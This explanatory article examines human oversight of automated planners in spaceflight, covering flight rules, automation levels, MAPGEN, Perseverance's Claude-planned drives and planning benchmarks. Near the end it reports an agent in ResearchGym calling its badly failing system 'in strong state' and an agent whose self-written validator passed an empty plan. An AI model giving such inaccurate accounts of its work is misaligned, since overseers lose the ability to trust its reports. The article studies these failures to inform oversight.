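# Human oversight of automated planning systems in safety-critical autonomy

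## Automated plans, physical limits and the people who approve them

An automated planner is software that chooses and orders actions to reach a goal. Planners propose drives for planetary rovers, routes for aircraft, interventions in chemical plants and courses of treatment for patients. Some of these plans would exceed a physical limit if carried out, and in these fields the damage can be permanent. Human oversight means that people examine a proposed plan, approve or refuse it, and can still stop or change it later. Other programs usually help them by testing the plan beforehand or monitoring its execution.

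In an invented example, a solar-powered rover has 800 watt-hours (Wh) in its battery late in the Martian afternoon. Its planner proposes a 300-metre drive to a rock outcrop, then a set of photographs. Driving uses 1.2 Wh per metre, or 360 Wh in total, and the photographs use 40 Wh, so the rover finishes work with 400 Wh. The heaters then need 250 Wh to keep the electronics warm overnight, which would leave 150 Wh just before dawn. The engineers have ruled that the charge must never fall below 200 Wh, so the plan breaks their limit, although it looks sensible on a map and on the day's timeline. A drive of 240 metres, with the photographs taken from further away, would leave 222 Wh before dawn.

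The rover's *state* is its condition at one moment: position, tilt, charge and time of day. A *plan* is an ordered set of actions, each of which changes the state. The *goal* is a condition the plan should bring about, here a set of stored photographs of the outcrop. A *hard constraint* is a limit a plan must never break, such as the 200 Wh floor. A *preference* is something a plan should achieve if possible but may give up, such as taking the photographs from close range.

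A model f predicts each state from the previous state and the next action as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The battery rule is then charge(sₜ) ≥ 200 Wh for every t. The rule must cover every state because a check only at dusk would allow the 300-metre drive. The planner must find the plan with the highest preference score among those that reach the goal and satisfy every hard constraint in every state.

The battery rule could instead be included in the score, as a penalty of w points for each watt-hour of shortfall. The long drive earns 10 points for its close-up photographs and the short drive earns 6. The long drive falls 50 Wh short, so it scores 10 − 50w and wins whenever w is below 0.08. A heavier penalty corrects this choice, but a more valuable outcrop could reverse it again, even though the outcrop's value has no effect on the battery. If the electronics freeze, the mission loses these photographs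 and all later ones. The 200 Wh floor is a human choice. Engineers normally set such a floor some way above the point of real failure, and an authorised person may sometimes relax it, but the planner may not.

### Three kinds of planner

Constraint-based search chooses from limited sets of options, such as which robot goes where, in what order and when. The program tries combinations, discards those that break a written constraint, and keeps the best of the rest. *Plan Generation for Multi-Robot Missions Requiring Active Operator Involvement*, by Siboulet, Bit-Monnot and colleagues, applies this method to two ground vehicles and three drones crossing a network of points. One point was off limits between seconds 10 and 20, two pairs of tasks had to start together, and one task had to precede another. When set to find the shortest mission, the planner produced a schedule that met all these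 conditions but packed in so much activity that it exceeded the mental load the researchers wanted to place on the supervising operator. The planner's objective and constraints did not yet represent the operator, so the researchers added measures of supervision, knowledge of the terrain and background mental load. A planner of this kind can guarantee that its plan satisfies the written constraints, but not that those constraints include every relevant limit or that the numbers in the model are correct.

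Numerical optimisation treats a plan as a set of quantities, such as speeds, headings or power levels, and adjusts them to improve a score while equations express the limits. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a planner that scheduled electrical loads in a simulated space habitat with no crew aboard. Its equations capped both the power drawn at any instant and the total energy used over a two-hour horizon. Other rules covered the equipment: one system, for instance, could not stay off for more than 30 minutes. The test ran 13 real and simulated loads through a 55-minute eclipse, and the solver produced a new plan every five minutes or whenever a fault appeared. (The solver mixed optimisation with constraint programming, so the boundary between these two kinds of planner is loose.)

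This planner represents the energy limit explicitly, which is a strength, but the solver cannot check whether its equations still match the hardware. If a battery loses half its capacity, the plans will be wrong until a person or another system updates the capacity figure. Frank's team therefore paired the planner with software that monitored 208 parameters and could detect 159 faults. Many optimisers that work on curved trajectories can also miss a violation that occurs between two samples, because they test the limits only at sampled moments.

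A language model generates a plan as text, using patterns from its training and any documents, images and data its users supply. In spaceflight, the leading recent case is the Perseverance rover, run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes planned by Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic. The models used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify boulder fields, sand ripples and similar features, then produced a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude then wrote the commands in the rover's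 own markup language, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised the result.

A language model can draw on knowledge about hazards that nobody has turned into an equation, and it can write code to calculate a battery's charge. But unlike a solver's search, text generation has no step that rules out every plan that breaks a limit. Telling the model to keep the charge above 200 Wh makes compliance more likely, but a separate check has to confirm it. According to Anthropic, Claude also had no photographs taken from the ground. In these, the drivers could see more precisely where sand ripples bordered a tight passage, so they split that part of the route into shorter segments. Any planner working only from the orbital images would have lacked the same information.

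### From proposal to execution

All three kinds of planner can produce a plan that the machine cannot safely carry out. Operators therefore place safeguards between the planner and the machine, and keep some in force while the machine acts. The full chain runs as follows:

1. Proposal: the planner produces a plan.
2. Constraint check: a constraint checker, which is a program separate from the planner, accepts or rejects the plan by testing it against the stated hard constraints.
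3. Simulation: a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular vehicle or plant, predicts what the plan will do.
4. Human review: a reviewer examines the plan and the results of the earlier tests.
5. Sign-off: a named person approves the plan, and without that approval nobody carries it out.
6. Execution within limits: a runtime guard, a simple and trusted mechanism, watches the machine and takes over before it breaks a hard constraint.
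7. Override: an authorised person breaks or relaxes a rule in a particular case and records the decision as a waiver.

Real operations merge or skip some of these steps, and an override can come well before execution. In the Perseverance drives, the engineers ran the commands through JPL's digital twin and, according to NASA JPL, verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables (quantities a spacecraft measures and reports) before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route and made changes that Anthropic calls minor.

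A navigation system on the rover steered around obstacles between the approved waypoints, so it was in effect a second planner making choices that nobody on Earth had seen beforehand. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how the rover's drivers reconstruct those choices afterwards, including why the rover took one path over the alternatives. Neither NASA JPL nor Anthropic reports a plan that the simulation rejected. The two successful drives are good evidence that a language model can fit into the chain, but we can't infer much from them about how many bad plans the chain would stop.

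### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

How much authority the planner has is a separate design choice from how it works. The standard scale of that authority goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The version below follows Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, which takes its list from Sheridan's work.

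| Level | What the automation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person if asked |
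| 9 | Acts, then informs the person if it selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

At level 5, management by consent, the automation acts only after a person agrees. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it. If the person doesn't respond because they are busy, asleep or unsure, the plan goes ahead only under management by exception. Airliners use both. The Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it, but modern flight management systems will otherwise fly a whole programmed route unless the crew intervenes.

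A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four types of function, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Perseverance route sat at about level 5, since people had to approve it before transmission, while the steering between waypoints sat at level 7 or above. This is partly because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so a controller on Earth cannot veto a turn of the wheels and has to approve the whole plan in advance.

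When people can veto an automated plan, it is hard for them to judge when to step in. Dekker and Woods prepared working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions, then gave the group simulated incidents to resolve together. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify taking back authority and added to their own workload, while those who waited had to take over as the situation was getting worse. An automatic alert did not solve this problem, because its designers had to fix a threshold in advance and typically set it too early or too late. Because the incidents were simulated and the system did not yet exist, the study cannot show how often controllers would fail. But a 1976 report had already found the same pattern in working steel plants, where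 supervisors of newly automated processes, unsure whether their own actions would interfere with the automatic correction, often left anomalies to escalate.

Requiring consent avoids the problem of timing, but a person who approves dozens of sound plans may begin to approve them as a formality, or fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The levels do not distinguish careful from careless approval, since both count as level 5. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic process-control simulators, agree with an earlier critic that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale is best used as a vocabulary for who may act and when, and is a poor basis for predicting how well people will perform.

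### The tasks that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the person overseeing an automated system may be badly placed to do the job. A designer who considers human operators unreliable tries to remove them by automating every task that he or she can specify. The same operators are then left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

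Both depend on skills that operators stop using when a process is automated. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

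Watching is no easier, because vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The most serious difficulty is checking the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If engineers install a computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more accurately than a person, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, using the judgement the engineers considered inadequate.

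Part of this argument applies less to the review of plans because it depends on time pressure, and Bainbridge accepts that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A rover team that examines a plan before transmission has far more time than a plant operator who must respond in seconds. Some properties of a plan are also much easier to check than to achieve. Adding up the watt-hours takes a moment, even if finding the best route took a powerful solver, and a constraint checker can do the sum more reliably than a person. The reviewer is then left with the questions nobody has managed to formalise, such as whether a patch of ground looks treacherous, and answering these requires experience of planning drives.

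The remedies Bainbridge discusses all have drawbacks. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Designers can make the computer decide using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Checking the computer also adds work. In one experiment she cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem it should reduce, to training, procedures and design as well as automation.

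Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. By contrast, the engineers on the Mars drives estimate that using Claude will halve the time spent on route planning, and Anthropic lists less time spent on training among the benefits. The people who corrected the route at the sand ripples belonged to a team with years of driving experience. The two drives could not test whether successors who learned the job mainly by reviewing a model's routes would make the same correction.

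## How mission control turns a proposed plan into commands

The engineers who changed Claude's route at the sand ripples were following a daily routine that rover teams have developed since 2004. A plan goes through several meetings before it is sent to Mars, and people can cut it back or refuse it at each one. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the routine for Curiosity, the car-sized rover that landed in Gale Crater in 2012.

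### A planning day for Curiosity

Curiosity's team plans on three timescales. Strategic plans cover weeks or months and set broad aims, such as driving to higher levels of Mount Sharp. A second group works about a week ahead and gives each day's team a skeleton plan, which lists the main objectives and how much energy, time and data the rover may use. The daily team fills in the details and produces the commands. Just after the landing, this daily work took 16 hours over two shifts. Within three years, experience and better software had cut it to one 9.5-hour shift.

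The day starts with the latest data from the rover. Engineers assess the rover's health, review how the previous plan went and announce any restrictions on the new one. These restrictions can rule out an activity before anyone has drafted it, and so can late data. If the photographs from the end of a drive won't reach Earth until the working day is nearly over, the team waits for them before planning the next drive. Until then, it avoids any activity that would make the photographs useless, such as driving away from the spot they show.

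Next, scientists and engineers draft their own parts of the plan, and a Science Planner merges them with the skeleton. The whole group compares the result with the predicted time, energy and data volume, then shortens or drops activities that don't fit. According to JPL's *Science Operations*, written before the landing, the chair of this meeting leads the scientists to a consensus and decides for them if they can't reach one.

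The energy prediction should catch a plan like the 300-metre drive in the invented example. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* how it works for Perseverance, whose team edits a shared plan in a web application also called COCPIT. Each type of activity has formulas for its duration and power use. COCPIT turns the plan into a list of changes in electrical load, and a separate power model calculates the battery's charge at the start, at the end and at its lowest point, which is the figure to compare with a battery floor. The rover regularly reports its actual charge, which the team uses to update the model.

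At a second meeting, Curiosity's team reviews any significant changes, checks the resources again and formally approves the activity plan. The rover can't read this plan, so specialists translate it into lists of commands called sequences. Each instrument has an uplink lead who writes and validates its sequences, while the rover planners, also called drivers, command the wheels and the arm. The day's master sequence wakes the computer, starts each block of activity and ends any block that runs too long. Each block includes a margin of spare minutes because the time needed to focus a camera or compress an image varies.

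Each group then tests its own sequences, and a Sequence Integration Engineer combines them, simulates their execution and checks them against the flight rules, partly by hand and partly with software. Drivers can find some problems earlier with a sequencing tool, described in Tech Briefs, that displays the rover's predicted motion and checks for violations of flight and safety rules. The team reviews the remaining flight-rule issues and decides how to handle each. At the Command Approval Meeting, the last of the day, the team reviews the final checks and decides whether to permit transmission.

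The commands reach Curiosity during its morning, and the next routine chance to send new ones comes a sol later. Before a weekend the team sends several sols of commands at once. The rover still listens every morning in case of an emergency, but it usually receives nothing.

Neither JPL nor Gaines and colleagues describe formal veto powers, and the team gives both formal approvals. It is also hard to know how many ideas the routine stops. *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* (Kivrak, 2022) explains that a Perseverance team's documentarian records each day's decisions and the reasons for them. But Gaines and colleagues found that Curiosity's experienced planners discarded many ideas without writing them down, because they already knew what would fit.

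All this checking can leave some of a rover's capacity unused. Gaines and colleagues studied three of Curiosity's science campaigns, interviewed 13 people who ran the rover, and concluded that it often had more energy and time available than the team could use. Several interviewees blamed the effort of producing and validating commands. Inaccurate resource models can also lead the team to cut activities that would have been safe. An automated planner could recover some of this capacity, but partly by reducing the hours people spend working through the plan.

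### Flight rules

A flight rule is a limit or decision, agreed in advance, that tells controllers what to do in a given situation. Some are hard constraints on a plan. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, give the example of a rule against moving a rover's arm while the rover is driving. Others prescribe a response to a fault. NASA's account of the Apollo mission rules recommends writing down responses to as many abnormal situations as practical, because this forces everyone planning the mission to coordinate their work. It also helps to train controllers and crews for situations that no rule covers.

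Setting limits in advance matters because a planning shift is a bad time to decide how much risk to accept. The team may have a half-finished plan, a transmission deadline and a rock that the rover will never pass again. Engineers who set a minimum battery level months earlier didn't know about that rock, so they could consider the battery without weighing the two against each other. This works only if people can't easily rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Staff could therefore change NASA's *STS Operational Flight Rules* (1988), the rulebook for all Space Shuttle flights, only through a set procedure. A separate annex held the rules for each particular flight.

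Limits agreed in advance can still be wrong. Perseverance landed with software that would not steer the rover over ground tilted by more than 16 degrees, a figure based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that this caution did little to hinder the rover for three years. Then, between 20 March and 24 May 2024, steep or rocky ground prevented the rover from using its self-steering. A working group reviewed the limits, ran many randomised simulations and raised the permitted tilt. A separate study like this is the right way to relax a limit, rather than leaving the decision to a team that wants to climb a slope that day.

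Teams treat guidelines more flexibly than hard constraints. In March 2025, Perseverance's operators noticed that a rock called Great Mountain was too uneven for their guidelines on placing the drill. The scientists wanted it badly, so the team accepted the risk, and the drill slipped and stopped before it had ground a usable patch. A slip of this kind rarely threatens the hardware. When the scientists chose another awkward rock in July, the operators first discussed whether the attempt could damage the rover or would merely trigger an automatic stop. They went ahead once they were satisfied that it was only the latter. (Breaking a hard constraint would require a waiver.)

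### MAPGEN and the people who used it

NASA had already put an automated planner into this routine in January 2004, when Spirit and Opportunity landed. The team had 19.5 hours each sol to analyse a rover's data and send new commands. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than the rover could make, to avoid wasting capacity, so someone had to choose among them. MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator) helped with this choice. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues explain in *MAPGEN* that it combined an existing plan editor with a constraint-based planner. The editor alone could identify a broken rule but not help fix it.

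MAPGEN kept the plan consistent while people chose activities and moved them around. Suppose that a camera heater must run for at least 25 minutes before a panorama, which takes 40 minutes and must finish by 13:00. The rover wakes at 11:00. If h is the time the heater starts and p the time the panorama starts, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 11:00
- p − h ≥ 25 minutes
- p ≤ 12:20

Together, the constraints allow h to fall between 11:00 and 11:55, and p between 11:25 and 12:20. If a person dragged the panorama to 11:40, MAPGEN would start the heater by 11:15. If the person tried to drag it to 11:10, it would stop at 11:25. Because each constraint limits a single time or the gap between two times, a standard algorithm can calculate these ranges quickly, even for a large plan. It can also detect a contradiction, which appears as a loop of constraints that would require an event to happen before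 itself.

A rule that two activities must not overlap is harder, because either could go first. MAPGEN picked an order and kept to it, so dragging the first activity later pushed the second later too. To swap the two, users had a separate command that temporarily relaxed the order.

The operators readily used this background enforcement but resisted full automation. They rarely used MAPGEN's command for planning everything at once, although the plans it produced included nearly as many observations as possible. They preferred to select a few requests, let the software fit them into the existing plan, look at the result and add some more. They could also place a single activity near a chosen time.

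Bresina and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, the person running MAPGEN had to present the plan at an approval meeting, defend it against criticism from scientists and engineers, and sign off on its validity. A plan that the software had built all at once had no intuitive structure and was too hard to analyse in the time available. Second, the software did not represent much of what the scientists cared about. For example, a user could require a measurement to fall between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not tell the planner that closer to noon was better.

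MAPGEN's clearest weakness was in explaining why it couldn't fit an activity into a plan. It could display a minimal set of constraints that contradicted one another, but the set might contain hundreds. Operators found this feature useful for editing constraints, but only the developers used it while building a plan. The developers later found ways to shrink the explanations about tenfold, which could still leave dozens of constraints to read. Users also wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged a plan. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on, but never had the chance to build it.

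These findings come from MAPGEN's developers, who give no counts of how often operators used each command or how many errors they caught. Still, the developers had little reason to make up operators' dislike of their most automated feature. The episode suggests that a slightly worse plan can be better for oversight if the person who signs it can explain it. Bresina (2007) reports in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that the lessons influenced the planning software for Curiosity.

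The preference for human control continued with Perseverance, whose team began the mission by fixing each major block of activity at an exact time. A scheduling program then checked those times and added the necessary heating and computer wake-ups. The rover also has an onboard planner that can adjust the schedule to the battery's actual performance (Reich and Chien, 2025). Building plans by hand also teaches people to judge them. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a new planner for Opportunity writes that "reading the training documents only gets you so far" and describes learning the job by watching experienced colleagues through whole shifts.

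### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

Perseverance's drivers usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, using orbital images and photographs from the rover. For two drives in December 2025, they had Claude place the waypoints through Claude Code, a tool in which the model can write software. Claude worked from orbital images, slope data and lessons from earlier drives, and wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language. COCPIT stores its plans in the same language, so the team already had tools for handling such files.

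Claude could criticise its own route and catch a ten-metre segment that crossed a boulder field it had already identified. This self-criticism is a weak safeguard against missing information, because Claude had the same images as when it planned the route.

JPL's simulation came next. NASA JPL says the check of more than 500,000 variables was meant to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it was meant to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. These are different tests, since a compatible command can still send the rover into soft sand. Neither organisation breaks down the 500,000 variables, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the simulation tested the terrain.

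Anthropic attributes the best-documented correction, the shorter segments between the sand ripples, to ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen, rather than to the simulation. An orbital map that the team sent to Perseverance that month had pixels 50 centimetres across, so a ripple a metre wide would span only two pixels. A photograph from the ground can show much more precisely where the sand begins. Closer waypoints also leave the rover less room to choose its own path between them, which is useful when there is sand on both sides.

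Sand can strand a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. Slope data may not reveal the danger, because the danger depends on how well the ground supports and grips the wheels. People can misjudge this too. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's team chose a route up a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that looked much like ground rovers had crossed easily before. The surface was so loose that repeated drives stopped early, and the rover got up only after the drivers found a rockier line and tried driving backwards and across the slope. A fair assessment would therefore compare Claude's routes with those that skilled people draw, which are sometimes wrong too.

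The official accounts also disagree about what information the model had. NASA JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. Anthropic says the model lacked the ground-level images and that drivers changed the route. JPL may mean only that the model used the same orbital images as human planners. Anthropic's account is more specific and less flattering to the company's own product, so it is probably more reliable on this point.

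The success of both drives is only weak evidence that the model is a reliable planner. If each drive had an independent probability q of failing, both would succeed with probability (1 − q)². That is 25% even for a planner that fails half the time, so two successes can't rule out a terrible one. The distances weren't exceptional either, since Perseverance had driven 411.7 metres in a single sol that June.

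The successes also cannot be credited to Claude alone, because drivers had corrected the route and the rover did some of the steering. Perseverance drove about 75% of its first 42 kilometres in its standard self-steering mode, according to a table by Maimone and colleagues, although their text puts the autonomous share at over 90%. In that mode the rover avoids obstacles it detects and any zones that drivers have marked as forbidden, so a mediocre route might have ended just as well. To isolate Claude's contribution, JPL would have to compare its unedited routes with routes that drivers drew for the same ground, and neither organisation reports such a comparison.

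Both are describing their own work, and Anthropic sells the model. Maimone and colleagues do not discuss either drive in their technical review of the rover's operations up to late December 2025, although it covers the dates of both. They do report that 25 people left the robotic operations team, which had up to 60 members, in about 15 months, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of them. A planner that saves time is valuable to a team this depleted, but the departures also leave fewer people who can recognise a bad route.

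JPL wants its rovers to drive much further on a single plan. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance located itself on a stored orbital map, an ability that should make kilometre-long drives possible. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the mission, expects generative AI to help with drives of that length. But Gaines and colleagues found that Curiosity's team sometimes had to shorten drives because it couldn't see far enough ahead to plan them. The drivers would have no ground-level photographs of much of a kilometre-long route. They would have to review those stretches using the same orbital images as the model, and could easily miss the same ripples.

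## Why a planner can be confident about an impossible plan

A planner tests its proposals against its own description of the machine and the ground, so a plan can pass that test and still be impossible. A language model planning a long route photographed only from orbit could send a rover through loose sand and label the route safe. A solver could choose the same route and prove it was the best available. In both cases the planner's description misrepresents the sand or omits it, so the output gives a reviewer no sign of the error.

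### Four causes of impossible plans

The simplest cause is a limit missing from the planner's description of the problem. Suppose the rover in the invented example must also let its motors cool after every 200 metres, but nobody has included this limit. A non-stop drive of 240 metres would satisfy every written constraint but overheat the motors. More computing time would not help, because the planner would only find a better plan for the same incomplete description.

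A planner can also have the right limit but a wrong or outdated value. The 240-metre drive left 222 Wh before dawn at 1.2 Wh per metre. At 1.3 Wh per metre it would leave 198 Wh, so an error of about 8% would break the 200 Wh floor. Tests on Earth can produce such errors. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes wheel tests aboard aircraft that briefly reproduced reduced gravity. The wheels gripped less and sank further than in ground tests with the same load on each wheel. Engineers who lighten a test rover to its Martian weight may therefore still get figures that are too optimistic.

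Optimisation adds its own bias, even when the planner's model is right on average. The rover can spend 310 Wh on driving after setting aside energy for the photographs, the heaters and the 200 Wh floor. Suppose that ten routes lead to the outcrop and each would really use 330 Wh, so none is feasible. The planner's estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 30 Wh. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 284 Wh, so the planner will usually choose a route that seems to leave energy to spare. With 100 such routes, the lowest estimate averages about 255 Wh. A more thorough search therefore makes the chosen plan look safer, although the rover would still be 20 Wh short.

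A language model may also solve a different problem from the one it was given. For example, if it applied the 200 Wh floor only at the end of the day's work, it would accept the 300-metre drive. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would find no errors. A solver applies the constraints exactly as written, but the person who writes them can misread the task in the same way.

### AstroAgentBench

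AstroAgentBench tests whether language models can produce valid plans for satellites. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first released it as *AstroReason-Bench*. The current version has seven task families, each with five test cases. The planners are agents, meaning language models running in software that lets them read files and write and run programs. Each agent had two hours per case and a library of optimisation and orbital-mechanics tools. The agents could run a verifier while they worked, but could not read its code. An external verifier then checked each agent's final file against the hard constraints.

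| Task family | What the agent plans | Examples of hard constraints | Valid plans out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEOSSP | Photographs of single places on Earth | Visibility, turning time, battery | 25 |
| SatNet | Antenna time for deep-space missions | Set-up time, maintenance, overlapping use | 23 |
| SPOT-5 | Which photographs to take, and with which camera | Conflicts between photographs, memory | 22 |
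| Stereo imaging | Matching photographs for 3D images | Height of the sun, pointing angle, turning time | 18 |
| Regional coverage | Strips of imagery across a region | Roll angle, battery, working time | 25 |
| Revisit constellation | Satellite orbits and repeated observations | Number of satellites, orbit, battery | 20 |
| Relay constellation | Extra satellites and the links between them | Earth blocking a link, links per satellite | 20 |

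A schedule can look reasonable but require a satellite to turn faster than it can. A satellite that turns through an angle Δθ with maximum acceleration α needs at least 2√(Δθ/α) seconds, provided it doesn't reach its top turning speed. If α is 0.2 degrees per second squared, a 20-degree turn takes 20 seconds. If the camera then needs five seconds to settle, the satellite can't take the two photographs 22 seconds apart, even though it can see both targets.

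| Agent system | Valid plans out of 35 | Valid plans that scored zero | Runs that wrote a plan before reading the task document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 1 | 17 |
| OpenCode with MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 6 | 15 |

Of the 175 runs, 22 (12.6%) ended with an invalid plan. Most of the invalid files were malformed or contained fields the agent had invented, so this percentage does not measure how often the agents proposed physically impossible actions.

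The clearest examples of solving the wrong problem come from Claude Code's regional-coverage runs. Under the short prompt, the agent was to use the files in one directory, but a document elsewhere defined the required format. In the run that Wang, Chen and colleagues trace, the agent listed only that directory and invented a field called roll_angle_deg instead of the required roll_deg. It then wrote its own validation program, which passed the 64-action plan. The official verifier recognised none of the actions and accepted the file as a valid but empty schedule. All five of Claude Code's regional plans were empty in this way.

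In a stereo-imaging run, the agent's own validation accepted a schedule that the official verifier rejected. An agent that misreads a task will probably build the same misreading into any validation program it writes. Passing that validation then shows only that the plan fits the agent's misreading.

Kimi's stereo-imaging plans had a subtler fault. The task document did not make clear which direction of sideways camera tilt counted as positive, and Kimi used the opposite convention from the verifier, so the satellites photographed the wrong side of their track. Each action was possible and the verifier accepted the plans, but hardly any of the photographs could form a stereo pair. Reversing the sign of the tilt in one schedule raised its coverage from about 2% to 89%.

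The count of valid plans that scored zero therefore understates how many were useless. It leaves out Claude Code's five empty regional plans, which averaged about 21 points out of 100 because the scoring rewarded unused actions and full batteries.

The two systems that produced the most invalid plans also most often started writing before reading the task document. The supporting software can't explain all of the difference between systems, since the same software, OpenCode, produced 34 valid plans with one model and 23 with another. Each system attempted each case only once, so small differences are unreliable. In a supplementary test, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, tried the same SPOT-5 case three times and scored 54.8 once and zero twice. Newer models now exist, and their failure rates may be quite different.

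The first version, released in January 2026, had five kinds of task and tested six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the tasks have changed too much for a fair comparison, but SatNet still uses the same measure of unmet demand, where lower is better. In the first version, the best agent scored 0.53 and a specialised solver scored 0.30. In the later version, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 and beat the same solver.

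The earlier agents could also treat a possible task as impossible. To connect two distant ground stations, nearly all of them looked for a single satellite visible from both, which the Earth's curvature usually rules out. DeepSeek V3.2 found none and concluded that the task was impossible, although a chain of satellites could have carried the signal.

### Planning since PlanBench

The belief that language models cannot plan comes in large part from PlanBench, a 2023 collection of small planning problems. In its best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Models often wrote plausible plans that failed validation. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a related 2023 study in which GPT-4's first attempts were valid on 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems. When GPT-4 judged plans, it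 accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

These results no longer describe the best models. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks, whereas Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used up to 477. Across eight types of problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks and the best conventional planner solved 234. Progress has been uneven. On Rovers, a puzzle loosely based on planetary exploration, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks and a conventional planner solved 34. On four sets of problems from PlanBench itself, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report success rates of 97–99% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 7–49% for GPT-5.4, both without a solver. (Another language model did the scoring.)

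A model that solves more problems may still fail to recognise an impossible one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. In one, a package had to arrive in a city whose only truck had been removed. The models recognised that no plan existed in 32 of 360 attempts at these unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

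A conventional planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists by ruling out every possibility, whereas a language model asked for a plan tends to write one anyway. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of which was trained for long reasoning. They cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Current models may do much better, but scores on solvable tasks can't establish that they do.

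### What "confidence" can mean

People use the word "confidence" for several properties of a planner's output, including fluent wording. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents that carry out AI research, reports that one agent described its system as "in strong state" when the system's average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The agent had not run a test that could support the statement.

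A language model generates "Confidence: 80%" in the same way as the rest of its text, even though the percentage looks more like a measurement. *ConfTuner* (2025) therefore trains models specifically to make the number match their real chance of being correct.

A token probability, which is the probability a model assigns to the next small piece of text, can be more informative than the confidence percentage the model states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers, right or wrong, while a measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. However, a whole plan's score is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer description scores lower even if the plan is just as good.

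An optimiser's score measures how well a plan meets the planner's objective. Even a proof that no plan scores higher holds only for the equations as written.

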